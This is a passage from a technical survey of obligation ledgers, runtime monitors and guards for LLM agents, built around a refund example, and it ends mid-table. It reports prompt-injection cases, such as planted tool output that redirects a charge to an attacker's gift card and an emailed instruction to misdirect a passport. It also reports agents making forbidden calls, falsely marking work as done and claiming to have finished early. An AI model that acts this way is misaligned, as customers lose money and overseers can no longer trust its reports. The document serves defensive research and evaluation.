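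The controller marks R1 as "submitted" before it calls the payment service. If the program crashes after the money has left but before the reply arrives, the ledger shows a payment in progress, and the restarted controller can check the outcome with the payment service. If the controller called the service first, R1 would still be "ready" after such a crash, and the agent could pay again. *Epistemic-Probabilistic Model for Guarded Multi-Agent LLM Coordination* (2026) requires a lasting record of intent for every outside effect and a way to make a repeat harmless or to compensate for it. The guard check and the update must also use the same version of the ledger. Otherwise the customer could cancel the kettle refund after the guard had passed it but before the update. The paper states these as requirements for a working system, but its formal model doesn't cover them.

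*Who Holds the Pen?* (2026) requires every active mandatory obligation to have current evidence before a run can end. That evidence must describe an observation rather than a claim by the agent. Zhang, Yang and colleagues also define a failed ending, which lets a run stop with its failures on record when the work turns out to be impossible.

### The refund task with a ledger

| | Obligation | May start when | Closes when |
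|---|---|---|---|
| V | Verify the customer and find the order | Immediately | Both lookups succeed |
| A | Ask the supervisor about R1 | V is accepted | The supervisor decides |
| R1 | Refund the headphones, $140 | V is accepted and A produced an unused approval | The payment service returns a matching reference number |
| R2 | Refund the kettle, $45 | V is accepted | The payment service returns a matching reference number |
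| E | Email a confirmation | R1 and R2 are each accepted or cancelled | The mail service confirms an email that lists exactly the accepted refunds |

A further guard protects the payment tool. Each call must name a refund that is "ready" and match its item, amount and card.

In the correct run, the agent pays R1, and the reference number closes it. The customer's decision to keep the kettle cancels R2, which makes E ready. The remark about the $140 then concerns an obligation that is already "accepted", so the agent confirms the refund, sends the email and finishes.

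| What the agent tries | What the ledger shows | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Refund the headphones again | R1 is accepted | Refused |
| Refund the kettle after the customer keeps it | R2 is cancelled | Refused |
| Refund the headphones before the supervisor answers | R1 is blocked | Refused |
| Finish without the email | E is ready | Refused, with E listed as outstanding |
| Refund a third item | No such obligation | Refused |
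| Pay again after the first payment bounced | R3 has replaced R1 | Allowed after a new approval |

The last two outcomes depend on who can add rows. If the model can create obligations freely, it can add one for the third item and pay it without violating any guard. To limit this, the shop can require a customer message for each new refund, but the matcher still has to interpret the message.

A stricter type can limit the damage from some of the matcher's mistakes. For example, it could require notice from the payment service that the first refund failed before allowing a second for the same item. If the matcher then took the remark about the $140 as a new request, the controller couldn't open R3, because no such notice exists. But if the matcher misses the customer's decision to keep the kettle, this rule doesn't help, because R2 stays "ready" and a $45 payment passes every check.

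### From dialogue systems to obligation graphs

Obligation tracking long predates language models. In 1994, Traum and Allen's *Discourse Obligations in Dialogue Processing* described a conversational assistant for planning rail freight. Traum and Allen noticed that people usually answer a stranger's question even without sharing any of the stranger's goals, so they treated a question as creating an obligation to answer. A request created an obligation to accept or reject it, and a promise created an obligation to keep it.

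Their system stored each obligation as a type with a content. It kept each speaker's obligations on a stack, because people normally respond to the latest question first. The main loop dealt with obligations before anything else the system intended to do. The system removed an obligation as soon as it formed an intention to respond, and restored the obligation only if it dropped that intention. A refund agent with this rule would clear its obligation to send a confirmation email when it decided to write the email, before the mail service had sent anything.

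Work on business protocols added a creditor and a condition. *Interaction-Oriented Software Engineering* (2012) traces the idea of a commitment between a debtor and a creditor to Singh (1999), and protocols built from commitments to Yolum and Singh (2002). In $C(x, y, r, u)$, party $x$ commits to party $y$ that if $r$ becomes true, $x$ will bring about $u$. The parties can create, release, cancel, delegate or assign a commitment, and the protocol defines each message by its effect on the commitments. Later notations added deadlines. In an example from *An Evaluation of Communication Protocol Languages for Engineering Multiagent Systems* (2019), a buyer's acceptance creates a commitment to pay. The commitment takes effect if the seller delivers within three time units, and the buyer discharges it by paying within three more.

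*Obligation-Producing Actions in Situation Calculus* (Kalala, Kiringa and Yeap, 2026) formalises actions that create obligations. For example, unlocking a door obliges the agent to lock it later, and the obligation lasts until something explicitly ends it. Paying R1 likewise obliges the shop to send the customer a confirmation.

The 2026 graphs apply these ideas to tool calls. In *TraceGrant* (2026), an obligation is pending, active, verified or waived. A tool result counts as evidence only if it comes from the required tool and query, and a dependent action is allowed only after that evidence is in the ledger. In protocol systems, code could tell a release from a reminder because messages were of fixed kinds. A refund agent also needs a matcher to make such distinctions, because customers write free text.

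### Work owed later and proof required now

Some systems use "obligation" for a condition on an action that hasn't run yet. In *From Intent to Execution Grant* (2026), an obligation is a piece of evidence required before a high-risk action, and its status can be valid, unknown, missing, expired or conflict. Only "valid" discharges it. The supervisor's approval is an obligation in this sense, because the payment can't go ahead without it. The confirmation email is a duty that remains after the payment. Guards enforce the approval and the check on "finish" enforces the email, so an audit log that uses one word for both can be misleading.

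*Proof-Carrying Contracts* (Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi, 2026) uses "obligation" in the stricter sense, to mean a mathematical statement that the agent must prove before each tool call. The agent runs inside a sandbox called the Airlock, which derives the statement from a signed contract, a model of what the tool can do, and what the agent can see. The agent supplies a proof in Lean, a language for computer-checkable proofs, and the Airlock runs the call only if the proof is correct. Checking a proof is easy even when finding it takes a long search.

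In the main example, a family's agent hires a travel agency's agent to book three nights and obtain a visa. The contract caps spending at €2,000, allows only hotels rated at least 7 out of 10, and allows the passport to be sent only to the consulate. The agency's agent tries to book a hotel that pays the agency a commission. The hotel has no rating yet, so no valid proof exists and the booking fails. The agent requests a rating and gets a 5, and a second request returns the same recorded 5. It then books a hotel rated 8 for €900. When it follows an emailed instruction to send the passport to another address, that call fails too. Neither the commission-paying booking nor the disclosure can satisfy the contract, so the Airlock doesn't need to detect a bribe or a malicious email.

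The contract sets no limit on individual payments. After the first booking, the agent can divide the remaining €1,100 in any way, provided it can prove that each charge, including fees, keeps the total within €2,000. Ciliberto and colleagues prove that the clauses hold throughout execution for any agent, including a malicious one, under assumptions about the Airlock and its tools.

The Airlock also holds €300 for the agency. It releases the money when the agent proves that the trip is booked and the visa granted, and returns it to the family if the consulate refuses the visa or 30 days pass. The contract can withhold payment until the bookings are done, but it cannot make the agent finish them.

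### Refusing an action and forcing one

This limit applies to any monitor that can only refuse. Schneider, in *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000), studied monitors that watch a program step by step and halt it before a violation. Such monitors can enforce only *safety properties*, which rule out some identifiable bad event. Let $P$ be the set of acceptable runs, $\sigma$ a run and $\sigma[..i]$ its first $i$ steps. $P$ is a safety property if

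$$\sigma \notin P \;\Rightarrow\; \exists i \;\, \forall \tau : \; \sigma[..i]\,\tau \notin P$$

In words, every unacceptable run reaches a point after which no continuation $\tau$ can repair it. "Never refund an item twice" qualifies, because nothing after the second refund can make the run acceptable. "Eventually send the email" doesn't qualify, because the agent could still send it after any delay, so there is no step at which a monitor should intervene.

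In Schneider's example, a seller has taken a customer's money. A monitor can stop the seller from doing anything except providing the service, but the seller can still do nothing.

A monitor that can only refuse actions can't enforce a deadline such as "send the email within an hour", because it can't stop the clock. The deadline is still a safety property, since missing it is an identifiable bad event. A limit of ten further actions is enforceable because the monitor can halt the agent before the eleventh, though halting it doesn't send the email. *Enforceable Security Policies Revisited*, by Basin, Jugé and colleagues, refines the theory by separating actions a monitor can prevent from those it can only observe. In the refund task, the monitor can only observe the customer's messages and the passing of time.

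A monitor that can hold back a program's actions and insert its own can enforce more rules. Ligatti, Bauer and Walker, in *Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors* (2005), call such a monitor an *edit automaton*. For example, it can enforce the rule that a program which does anything must eventually perform an audit. The monitor holds back each action but reports to the program that the action succeeded, then releases all the held actions once the program performs the audit. If the program never does, none of its actions affect the outside world.

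This trick works only for actions that can be delayed. Ligatti and colleagues note that a monitor can't pretend to send an email and then wait for the reply. A refund can't be delayed this way either, because the confirmation needs a reference number that exists only after the payment service has paid.

*What Can Be Enforced?* (Ray, 2026) applies the theory to language-model agents and reaches the same limit for the rule "every pay is eventually followed by a confirm". The gate can't undo a payment once it has allowed it, and if it blocks the payment, it also stops agents that would have sent the confirmation. Ray proves that a gate can enforce a rule exactly, without disturbing compliant runs, only if the rule is a safety property and the gate has enough memory to detect when a run is about to break it. Letting the gate substitute a different action doesn't enlarge this class of rules.

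The ledger gets around the limit by replacing "eventually send the email" with "never finish while E is unresolved", a safety property that the controller can enforce by refusing to finish. The agent may still loop or crash, so a builder also needs a timer that alerts a person. For a standard confirmation, the controller can insert the action and send a template itself. It can't do this for work that needs the model's judgement, and sending the template still fails if the mail service is down.

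Checking a plan before it starts can provide some of the missing foresight. In *Soteria* (He, Desai and colleagues, 2026), the model writes its plan as states joined by guarded tool calls, and an automatic verifier checks every path through the plan against the rules. For example, the verifier rejects a plan that looks up an airline reservation, checks that the customer booked it within the last 24 hours, and cancels it. The airline also requires a check that no flight in the reservation has been flown, and the plan omits it. The verifier can likewise reject a refund plan if any path ends before the email is sent.

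The verifier also looks for dead ends. If $\Sigma(s)$ describes everything that could be true in state $s$, and $g_1, \dots, g_n$ are the guards on the ways out, the verifier requires

$$\Sigma(s) \Rightarrow (g_1 \vee \dots \vee g_n)$$

so that at least one exit is always available. Even a correct plan can't force the model to carry it out. By default, the agent sees the remaining steps as guidance, while a separate monitor blocks calls that would break a rule. A strict mode permits only the plan's own transitions.

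### A bounded ledger is still a finite machine

If the number of obligations is limited and each field has finitely many values, a ledger has finitely many possible contents, and a flat state machine could represent each one as a state. Obligation tracking therefore can't enforce anything that a large enough flat machine couldn't. Its advantage is that people can write and read the rules, because five rows with a status column replace more than a thousand separate states.

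Schneider used the same shorthand. A monitor's state can consist of several variables, and its transitions can be guarded commands, which pair a condition with an update. For example:

```
refund(item) when status[item] = ready
    → status[item] := submitted
```

This one line covers every item, whatever combination of statuses the other items have. Schneider uses a table of users, files and permissions in an example, and remarks that changes to access rights would be awkward to describe with a flat set of states.

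With no limit on the ledger, the equivalence no longer holds, and no general method can answer some questions about the rules. Ray shows that when rules use two counters that can go down as well as up, no program can decide in every case whether a rule is trivial. A program can decide this for a restricted class of rules that covers spending caps and revoked permissions.

### Checking every reachable state

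A program can test a small enough controller completely. It starts from the initial ledger and applies every event that could come next, such as an approval, a refusal, a cancellation, a declined card or any proposal from the agent. It repeats this for each new state until no new ones appear, and checks that the rules hold in every state. Exact amounts would create an enormous number of states, so the tester replaces a value like "$140" with a category like "above the limit".

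Soni (2026), in *Falsifiable Release Gates for Self-Improving Systems*, did this for an agent runtime in which every action needs a single-use token from a control component. The model of that component has 291 reachable states. In all of them, no action runs without a valid token, no token works twice, and once a supervisor stops an agent, it takes no action in any later step. Soni's models of the runtime's memory and of its tool-using agent have 273 reachable states each.

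A checker with a bug might report that everything is safe, so Soni gives it deliberately broken versions of each model and requires it to find the fault. In the core, it found a 4-step sequence that gets around the token check, a 5-step sequence that reuses a token, and an 8-step sequence in which an agent keeps acting after its supervisor has stopped it. These are the shortest sequences that produce each fault, because the search tries shorter ones first. A refund model could include a broken version that marks R1 as "submitted" only after paying. The checker should then find the sequence in which the program pays, crashes, restarts and pays again.

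The model can still differ from the running code, so Soni replays execution records through it. The model accepted a million legal records and rejected a hand-made one that skipped the token check. The legal records were synthetic, so they provide little evidence about whether the model matches real use.

### What the proofs assume

Every guarantee depends on a correct description of the tools. Soteria aborts a run when a tool returns a result that its description rules out, because the verified plan may no longer be valid. *Controller-Agnostic Runtime Safety Certificates* (Baheri and Wei, 2026) describes a method in which engineers reduce the transcript to a fixed list of true-or-false facts and list the possible results of each tool call. The method then uses logs to calculate an upper limit on the probability that an agent reaches an unsafe state within a set number of steps. The limit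 holds, with a chosen level of confidence, for any model that stays within the permitted actions, so engineers could replace the model without recalculating it.

The guarantee holds only if every possible tool result is listed, though listing an impossible one just makes that ceiling looser. If the list for the payment tool contains "paid" and "declined" but not "no reply", the calculation is unreliable if the tool times out. The facts also have to capture everything relevant in the transcript. If none of them records that a payment bounced, the controller can't distinguish a customer who has the money from one who doesn't.

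The recorded state also has to be right, and the wording of a guard determines what happens when a record is missing. *NOMOS* contrasts "Pay only if the supervisor has approved", which blocks the payment if the approval is missing from the ledger, with "Don't pay if the supervisor has refused", which allows the payment if the refusal is missing. In *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026), a guard that crashes also lets the call run, so that a programming error doesn't block legitimate work. For payments that can't be reversed, a shop would probably prefer that a crashed guard block the call.

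A proof covers only the routes to an action that are included in its model. Schneider warns that a rule against sending messages works only if its author has identified every way to send one. If the refund agent can also issue gift cards, the guard on the payment tool doesn't stop it from compensating the customer twice. *LEANGUARD* (2026) proves properties of its own guards in Lean and evaluates each call against trusted evidence, but someone still has to decide which evidence to trust.

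Some conditions also require judgement, such as whether an email contains personal data. Ray's result on exact enforcement assumes that these judgements are correct. When a fallible model makes them, Ray instead offers a statistical guarantee that limits how often the gate misses a violation, provided that future violations resemble those used to calibrate it. The gate may have to block everything to meet that limit. In the travel contract, both parties agree on a model and a prompt for rating hotels, and treat the model's verdict as the truth. The agent can then prove that a hotel has a recorded rating of 7 or more, and the Airlock will accept the proof even if the hotel is bad.

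### How the design fails

The simplest failure is an obligation that never enters the ledger. If the customer also asks for a return label and the matcher misses it, the controller will let the run finish because the ledger shows nothing outstanding. A wrong type can cause similar harm. If the matcher records a request for store credit as a refund, the agent sends money to the card, the reference number matches, and the ledger shows the work as done.

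A *false discharge* closes an obligation that the agent hasn't fulfilled. In *Beyond Corrected Memory*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out that a request to cancel an order doesn't show that the cancellation succeeded, and that a later event can undo a success. In one of their examples, two agents restore a server's security setting and record the same repair, but someone reverses one of the repairs before the deadline. If the log keeps only the repair, the two runs look identical. Removing this sort of evidence made 69 of 82 pairs of good and bad runs indistinguishable, and restoring it separated all 69. The same problem occurs when a refund bounces three days later, because the ledger will still show R1 as "accepted" unless the controller checks for bounce notices.

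Yu and colleagues allow a verdict of "undetermined" when the log doesn't cover where or when the agent might have acted. If an incomplete log has no record of a cancellation, that doesn't prove that none happened. Evidence can also go out of date during a run. If the agent emails a confirmation of both refunds and the customer then decides to keep the kettle, the mail service's receipt is genuine but no longer satisfies E.

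*Deadlock* occurs when unfinished work can't move. For example, E waits for R1, which waits for a supervisor who is on holiday. The controller correctly blocks both the payment and the end of the run, perhaps indefinitely. Two obligations can also wait for each other, as when the warehouse accepts returns only after a refund and the shop refunds only after a return. Soteria's check can find dead ends in a plan, provided the approval tool's description allows for no answer. Every wait needs a fallback, such as handing the case to a person. Baheri and Wei's design always permits an action that stops the run and calls a human.

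Duties can conflict even when each is reasonable. R1 is due within two days, but the supervisor may take three, and the gate can enforce only the approval rule. Shams, De Vos and colleagues (2017), in *Practical Reasoning with Norms for Autonomous Software Agents (Full Edition)*, note that an agent may be unable to satisfy all its norms. They give each duty or prohibition an activating action, a target action, a deadline and a penalty. In their earthquake scenario, the penalty is 5 points for building a shelter too soon after a tremor and 10 for failing to stop the water supply after detecting poison. The agent compares plans by total value and may break a rule when obeying it would lose more value than the penalty. A shop could rank its deadlines this way, but it wouldn't want the agent to skip an approval because the customer had waited long enough, so it would have to decide which rules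 are absolute and which the agent may trade off.

Someone also has to write the types. In work by He and colleagues, a model drafts the rules from a company's policy and tool descriptions, and the researchers then go through the policy clause by clause and write missing rules by hand. Checked rules can serve every later task in the same area. Ciliberto and colleagues propose reusable modules for common operations such as payments, and acknowledge that enforcement can't correct a wrong contract. A shop can use the same types for thousands of similar refunds, but for a one-off request, writing them may take longer than the work itself. Like stored skills, the types need maintenance. If the shop lowers its approval limit and nobody edits the guard, the controller will pay some refunds without the approval they now need, even though every proof about the old rule is still valid.

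## Tests of systems that track obligations

Proofs show what a controller will refuse, but not how often agents would make those mistakes without it or how much useful work the refusals prevent. Tests of obligation-tracking systems have measured some of this, though few isolate the effect of the obligation record. Some tests removed parts of the controller step by step, while others switched a whole guard on and off or used obligations only to judge finished work.

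### Stopping short and repeating work

Cai, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Push Your Agent*, studied a very simple obligation, a number to reach. In their benchmark, PushBench, an agent might have to find 50 items in a software project that match a description. Let $D_t$ be the set of different items the agent has submitted by step $t$, and let $V(x) = 1$ if a separate checking program accepts item $x$. The task is complete when

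$$|\{x \in D_t : V(x) = 1\}| \ge N$$

where $N$ is the target. Duplicates add nothing to the count, and neither does the agent's statement that it has finished.

The test compared three controllers on 36 such tasks, with targets from 10 to 100 items and the same step limits. The plain controller runs whatever the model requests. The gated controller does the same but does not let the run end until the count reaches the target. The tracking controller has the same gate and also keeps a record of submitted items and searched pages. It drops duplicates, and if the model repeats a search, it moves on to the next unseen page. The table gives the percentage of tasks completed by agents built with LangGraph, including a plain version with a general memory of its past actions.

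| Controller | GPT-4.1 mini | GPT-4.1 | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 8.3 | 30.6 | 16.7 |
| Gated | 2.8 | 38.9 | 22.2 |
| Plain, with general memory | 5.6 | 47.2 | 72.2 |
| Tracking | 72.2 | 72.2 | 77.8 |

Tracking eliminated early stopping and duplicate submissions. With GPT-5.4, the plain agent stopped early in 21 of the 36 tasks and ran out of steps in 9. The tracking agent never stopped early, and all 8 of its failures came from running out of steps. With GPT-4.1 mini, the plain agent never stopped early, so a gate that keeps it running would not help. It ran out of steps in 33 tasks, and about nine in ten of its submissions were duplicates.

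In an ablation with GPT-4.1, filtering duplicates did no better than the gate alone. Remembering searched pages raised success to 44.4%, and adding the duplicate filter did not change that. The rise to 72.2% came from a buffer that submits documents the agent has already seen in its searches. The buffer does part of the agent's job, so record-keeping alone doesn't explain the whole improvement.

With the strongest model, general memory did nearly as well as tracking, completing 26 tasks to tracking's 28. It did better on some harder work. In a second test, each item on a task list was a small job, such as checking a data file or correcting a file's metadata, and counted only after a checker accepted it. The plain and gated controllers completed none of the 24 task lists with any model. The tracking controller completed 12 with GPT-4.1 mini, 7 with GPT-4.1 and 6 with GPT-5.4. Letta, an agent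 framework built around long-term memory, completed 5, 12 and 11 with the same models.

The zeros for the plain controller may exaggerate the problem. GPT-5.4 didn't get a single job accepted with it, which looks more like trouble with the test's interface than a tendency to lose count. The tracking controller would fix both the interface trouble and the losing count, because it sends the agent back to unfinished jobs and prompts it to run the checker after an edit. A similar test on software repairs supports this reading. Tracking raised two basic agents from no completed tasks to 9 and 10 out of 24, but Aider, an established coding agent, completed 22 with or without it.

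Cai and colleagues gave the item-finding tasks to two finished products, Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6 and Codex with GPT-5.4. Each completed seven of nine tasks when the target was 50 items and three of nine when it was 100. Prompting them to keep a checklist of accepted items, duplicates, searched pages and the remaining count changed neither result. Neither product ran with the tracking controller, so it's unclear how much an enforced record would have helped.

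### Advice and refusal in a fixed procedure

*FlowAgent* (Shi, Cai and colleagues, 2025) tested a controller that keeps a simpler record than a ledger. The record contains the steps of a procedure, the earlier steps each one requires, and the steps already taken. Before the model responds, the controller tells it which steps aren't available yet. If the model proposes one anyway, the controller rejects the step and explains why.

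The steps include replies as well as tool calls. In a hospital-booking procedure, the agent can't tell a patient the result of a booking before calling the booking tool, even if the patient says "Just tell me the result of the appointment". The same kind of guard could stop a refund agent from announcing a refund it hadn't requested.

The baselines were ReAct agents with the procedure in their prompt as ordinary text, code or a flowchart. A model simulated the users, and GPT-4 Turbo judged whether each conversation had achieved the user's main goal. The tasks came from a company's own procedures and from two public dialogue collections, STAR and SGD. With GPT-4o and cooperative users, the controller scored 67.7% on the company's tasks, compared with 62.5% for the best ReAct version, and 42.8% on STAR, compared with 40.2%. On SGD, the controller scored slightly lower than ReAct, 32.8% compared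 with 34.6%.

The controller's lead was clearer when users changed their minds, skipped steps or wandered off the subject. Its success rates on the three sets were 32.0%, 10.2% and 7.2%, while the best ReAct scores were 18.2%, 5.2% and 4.0%. The controller's success rate still fell by more than half on every set, although Shi and colleagues call the decline slight.

They then removed the refusals, and after that the advice, in conversations with the same kind of disruption. The table shows the percentage of conversations that succeeded.

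| Controls in place | Company tasks | STAR | SGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice and refusals | 57.3 | 22.2 | 16.7 |
| Advice only | 55.7 | 20.8 | 8.3 |
| Neither | 43.8 | 12.5 | 7.7 |

Advice accounts for most of the gain on the company tasks and STAR, while refusals account for most of it on SGD. The comparison tests fairly well whether acting on the record helps, because the procedure is in the model's prompt throughout. No version had only refusals, so it doesn't show what refusals would do without advice. The controls also limited repeated calls and conversation length, so checks on the order of steps may not explain the whole effect.

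These scores can be compared only with each other. The complete system scores 57.3% on the company tasks in the ablation, but only 32.0% with GPT-4o and 30.2% with Qwen2-72B in the main test of disrupted conversations, and the paper doesn't name the model used in the ablation. It reports success and tool-call accuracy, but not how many steps agents skipped.

### Forbidden actions

*LEANGUARD* directly counts forbidden actions. Its guard allows a tool call only if a rule permits it, every applicable requirement holds, no prohibition applies and the check runs without error. In one example, a customer wants to exchange an item, and text planted in a tool's output tells the agent to charge the price difference to an attacker's gift card. The guard blocks the charge because the customer hasn't confirmed the exchange and the card isn't on the account. The agent then asks the customer, and the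 corrected call goes through.

The main test used 278 tasks from τ²-bench, which simulates customer service at a retailer, an airline and a telecom company. Five Qwen models, with 0.8 to 27 billion parameters, attempted each task once without a guard, once with a guard that refused without explanation, and once with a guard that named the broken rule and gave a hint when it refused.

| | No guard | Bare refusals | Refusals with reasons |
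|---|---|---|---|
| Forbidden calls that took effect | at least 33 | 0 | 0 |
| Task success, all (%) | 72.7 | 68.9 | 70.9 |
| Task success, retail (%) | 73.9 | 65.3 | 66.0 |
| Task success, airline (%) | 68.8 | 68.0 | 71.2 |
| Task success, telecom (%) | 73.3 | 73.0 | 75.8 |
| Calls stopped | – | 983 | 719 |
| Refused actions later completed properly | – | 34 | 48 |

The guarded runs had no forbidden calls by design, because the guard runs only the calls its policy allows. The unguarded result is more informative, with 33 forbidden calls in 28 of 1,390 runs (2%). The true number of forbidden calls is probably higher, since the logs couldn't show whether customers had consented to each change. With the guard on, 338 of the calls it stopped were changes the customer hadn't confirmed.

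The study never ran the guard without its history of earlier events, so it doesn't measure how much that history helped, but the types of error give some indication. Of the 33 calls, 17 broke a rule about earlier events, such as one requiring the agent to look up a flight before cancelling it, and a guard needs a history to catch these. Another 14 broke rules about the current state, such as cancelling a flight that has already departed, which a guard could catch by checking the database.

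Two other guards did not significantly change the number of runs in which forbidden calls took effect. There were 28 such runs without a guard, 22 with ToolSafe, which has a model judge each call, and 36 with Progent, which uses symbolic permission rules. However, this comparison favours the Lean guard because its own policy defines which calls count as forbidden.

A language model also judged the runs against the benchmark's full written policy. It flagged 9.7% of runs without a guard and 6.5% of runs with a guard that explained its refusals. Some of the remaining cases broke rules missing from the Lean policy, such as handing a customer to a human too early. In others, the judge was wrong because it lacked facts the guard had, such as that a phone line was abroad when the agent switched on roaming.

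### The cost of refusals

Overall task success fell from 72.7% to 70.9% with explained refusals, which could easily be chance, and to 68.9% with bare refusals, which is a statistically significant drop. Success fell most on retail tasks, the closest to the refund example, by about eight points with either kind of refusal. In a further test with four runs per task, Qwen3.5-4B lost 11.9 points in retail, so the drop there is probably real.

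Of 1,702 refused calls, 72 were refused by mistake because the software mishandled prices. Another 164 broke no rules except two that were stricter than the benchmark's policy. One of those rules limits changes to a retail order and was involved in 158 refusals, so it may explain part of the retail loss.

Agents rarely recovered from a refusal. When the refusal gave no reason, they repeated the same call 30% of the time. When it gave a reason, they repeated the call 22% of the time and met the missing requirement more often, but they still completed only 9.1% of refused actions. Many refused actions should never have gone ahead, so the ideal recovery rate is below 100%.

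*LEANGUARD* also includes a program that searches for a permitted version of a refused call and proves that the policy allows it. On recorded refusals, it found a permitted version for 88 of the 252 calls with an unacceptable argument, such as the wrong payment method. In 64 of the 88, it redirected a refund to the order's original payment method. The search took a median of 2 milliseconds, which is negligible next to a model call. The agents never received these corrections, so their effect on task success is unknown.

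The guard reduced success on legitimate tasks far more in tests on DTap, a benchmark of attacks that try to steer agents into harmful actions. Legitimate success fell from 53.1% to 12.5%. In these tests the guard could allow reading but not changes, so it stopped ordinary bookings, trades and emails along with the harmful ones. The success rate of attacks fell from 57.9% to 5.9% when they came through the user's request, and from 22.3% to 3.8% when they came through material the agent reads. On telecom tasks, which rarely need changes, legitimate success stayed at 75%, while the success rate of attacks through the user's request fell from 55.1% to 2.4%.

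In the 289 attacks that still succeeded, the harm was in what the agent wrote, such as a false bill amount or a request for card details. None involved a permitted change to any record. Likewise, a guard on the payment tool can't stop a refund agent from telling the customer that the second $140 is on its way.

Tracking can also save effort. In Cai and colleagues' item-finding tests, GPT-4.1 produced at least twice as many accepted items per step with the tracking controller as with the plain one, because it stopped spending steps on duplicates.

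### Accepting work as done

*Eureka*, the scientific research system that stores obligations as a graph, requires each accepted result to have a certificate showing that it passed its acceptance rule. In one test, the system completed all 170 long tasks and issued 3,948 certificates, about 23 per task. It accepted nothing without a certificate and never wrongly recorded a task as finished.

These figures show that the system can follow its rule across many linked obligations. Measuring how many errors the rule prevents would require comparing the system with a version that accepts uncertified work. Other results concern the overhead of keeping such a record. Building each prompt from only the currently relevant state reduced the median prompt length from 9,490 to 4,005 tokens without lowering the success rate. In 12,000 tests where something an obligation depended on had changed, the system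 avoided 65% of the repeated computation by updating only what was affected.

Hao, He and colleagues (2026), in *Interlock*, use obligations to decide whether finished office work is complete. Each obligation has supporting evidence, a set of people or objects it covers, a condition $\alpha$ for when it applies and a condition $\phi$ for what must then be true. For everything in the set, the finished work must satisfy

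$$\alpha = 1 \Rightarrow \phi = 1$$

For the confirmation email, the set would be the items the customer asked to return. The condition $\alpha$ would be that the shop refunded the item, and $\phi$ that the email lists it.

The set of obligations has to come from the source records, not from the agent's output. In one task, an agent's training schedule and publication list matched, but both left out two of the six employees who were due for training. A check that compared only the two documents would have missed the omission.

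The agent doesn't see the obligations while it works. Afterwards, a second agent inspects the files, runs scripts to check calculations and gives a verdict on each requirement. Hao and colleagues used these verdicts to select successful runs, then trained two Qwen models on those runs. On AutomationBench, a separate set of business tasks, one model's pass rate rose from 14.3% to 18.3% and the other's from 9.0% to 13.5%. Scores on tests of professional and legal work also rose.

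These gains came from training, so they don't show what would happen if a controller tracked the same obligations during a run. Hao and colleagues varied the judge and the range of training tasks but never removed the obligations, so their results also don't show how much of the gain came from the obligations.

The comparison of two judges is still useful for designing an acceptance check. One judge could only read a description of the files before and after the run, while the other could use scripts to open the files and recompute results. Training on runs chosen by the reading judge gave 13.2% on AutomationBench, slightly worse than no training. Training on runs chosen by the judge with scripts gave 18.3%, and that judge wrote only 11% more text. These scores are an indirect measure of the judges' accuracy, but they suggest that the reading judge accepted more flawed work.

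Even the better judge missed errors. In a payroll task, it passed a run on all 29 requirements, including the agent's correct decision to leave a $35 refund pending because nobody had approved it. When Hao and colleagues audited the files, they found that the agent had applied a tax rate of 19.5% instead of 22% and recorded a net payment of $77.28 instead of $74.88.

### Obligations the tests supplied

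Most of these tests started with obligations already written down. PushBench tasks include the target number, and a checker responds to each submission. Cai and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't directly apply when a person can judge progress only at the end. A shop would have a reference number for each payment, but no program to check whether it had understood everything in a customer's message.

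Shi and colleagues gave their controller complete procedures that a model had already converted into the required format. In the Interlock tasks, the obligations existed before the files the agent worked on, but Hao and colleagues still needed two reviews to keep the obligations intact. One traced each original requirement through the finished task, because a requirement missing from both the request and the marking scheme would otherwise go unnoticed. The other checked that the agent could have found every requirement in the material it received. *Eureka*, by contrast, builds its own graph from the task, but a certificate can cover only the obligations in that graph.

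A model drafted the Lean policies for τ²-bench, and the researchers corrected them by hand. The result was 45 rules for 43 tools.

The guard accepts each customer confirmation only once and only for one exact action. In a real shop, the customer could confirm on a separate screen, but in the tests another model read the conversation and decided whether the customer had agreed. It sometimes made mistakes, such as recording an approval without the payment limit the customer had set.

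## A controlled experiment: task state shown, told or enforced

FlowAgent's ablation came closest to measuring how strongly a record should influence an agent, but a language model judged its conversations, and no version simply showed the agent the record. Zhang and colleagues ran a fuller comparison, varying only how the agent received the task state and keeping the model, instructions and user requests the same.

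### The four set-ups

The record is a task-state machine,

$$G = (V, E, \sigma, \alpha)$$

where $V$ contains the steps of a project and $E$ the prerequisites, so that $(u, v) \in E$ means step $v$ needs step $u$ first. The function $\sigma$ gives each step its status (to do, blocked, done or cancelled). The set $\alpha$ holds finished steps that the user has explicitly ordered again. In the refund task, the headphone payment would enter $\alpha$ only if the customer asked for a new payment after the first one bounced. A message partway through the project can cancel a step, replace its prerequisites or drop one of them.

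| Set-up | What the agent sees | If it tries a forbidden step |
|---|---|---|
| Transcript | The instructions and the conversation so far | The step goes through |
| Checklist | The same, plus every step's true status with each message | The step goes through |
| Directives | The transcript, plus one line on the current request, such as "already DONE" with an instruction not to redo it | The step goes through |
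| Enforcement | The same directives | The gate refuses the step and tells the agent on the next turn |

The checklist came directly from the test program and was always correct. For directives and enforcement, the agent's own model built the record from the instructions, and Zhang and colleagues did not correct its mistakes. Both also needed a matcher to pick the relevant step. In this experiment, the matcher was another call to the same model, which also judged whether the user was ordering a repeat. With the test's standard wording, the matcher picked the right step at least 99.7% of the time.

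### A 44-turn project with traps

In each run, a scripted user leads the agent through a procurement project over 44 turns, asking for steps out of order and changing the plan once. The user twice requests a blocked step and twice mentions a finished step without asking the agent to repeat it, much as the refund customer mentions the $140 again. The user also asks about a cancelled step and once tells the agent to redo finished work.

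To carry out a step, the agent writes a line containing two codes: a step code that appears only in the instructions, and a work-order number that changes with every request. A program compares the line with the expected text, so no model grades the result. A valid line is the receipt that marks the step as done. Repeating an old line doesn't count as new work.

A run succeeds only if the agent makes no mistakes. It must do every permitted step exactly once when asked, do nothing blocked, cancelled or unrequested, and carry out the genuine repeat request. By this strict measure, Qwen3-235B working from the transcript succeeded in only 38% of its runs on the ten-step projects, although it handled 91.0% of scored turns correctly.

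### Success at each level of control

Each figure in the table is the percentage of 128 runs that succeeded. Qwen3-235B and Qwen3.6-35B are open models with 235 and 35 billion parameters. "Reasoning" means that the model generates lengthy reasoning before each reply. The fifteen-step projects also had more prerequisites.

| Set-up | 235B, 10 steps | 235B, 15 steps | 235B with reasoning, 10 steps | 235B with reasoning, 15 steps | 35B, 10 steps | 35B, 15 steps |
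|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transcript | 38 | 50 | 80 | 63 | 25 | 32 |
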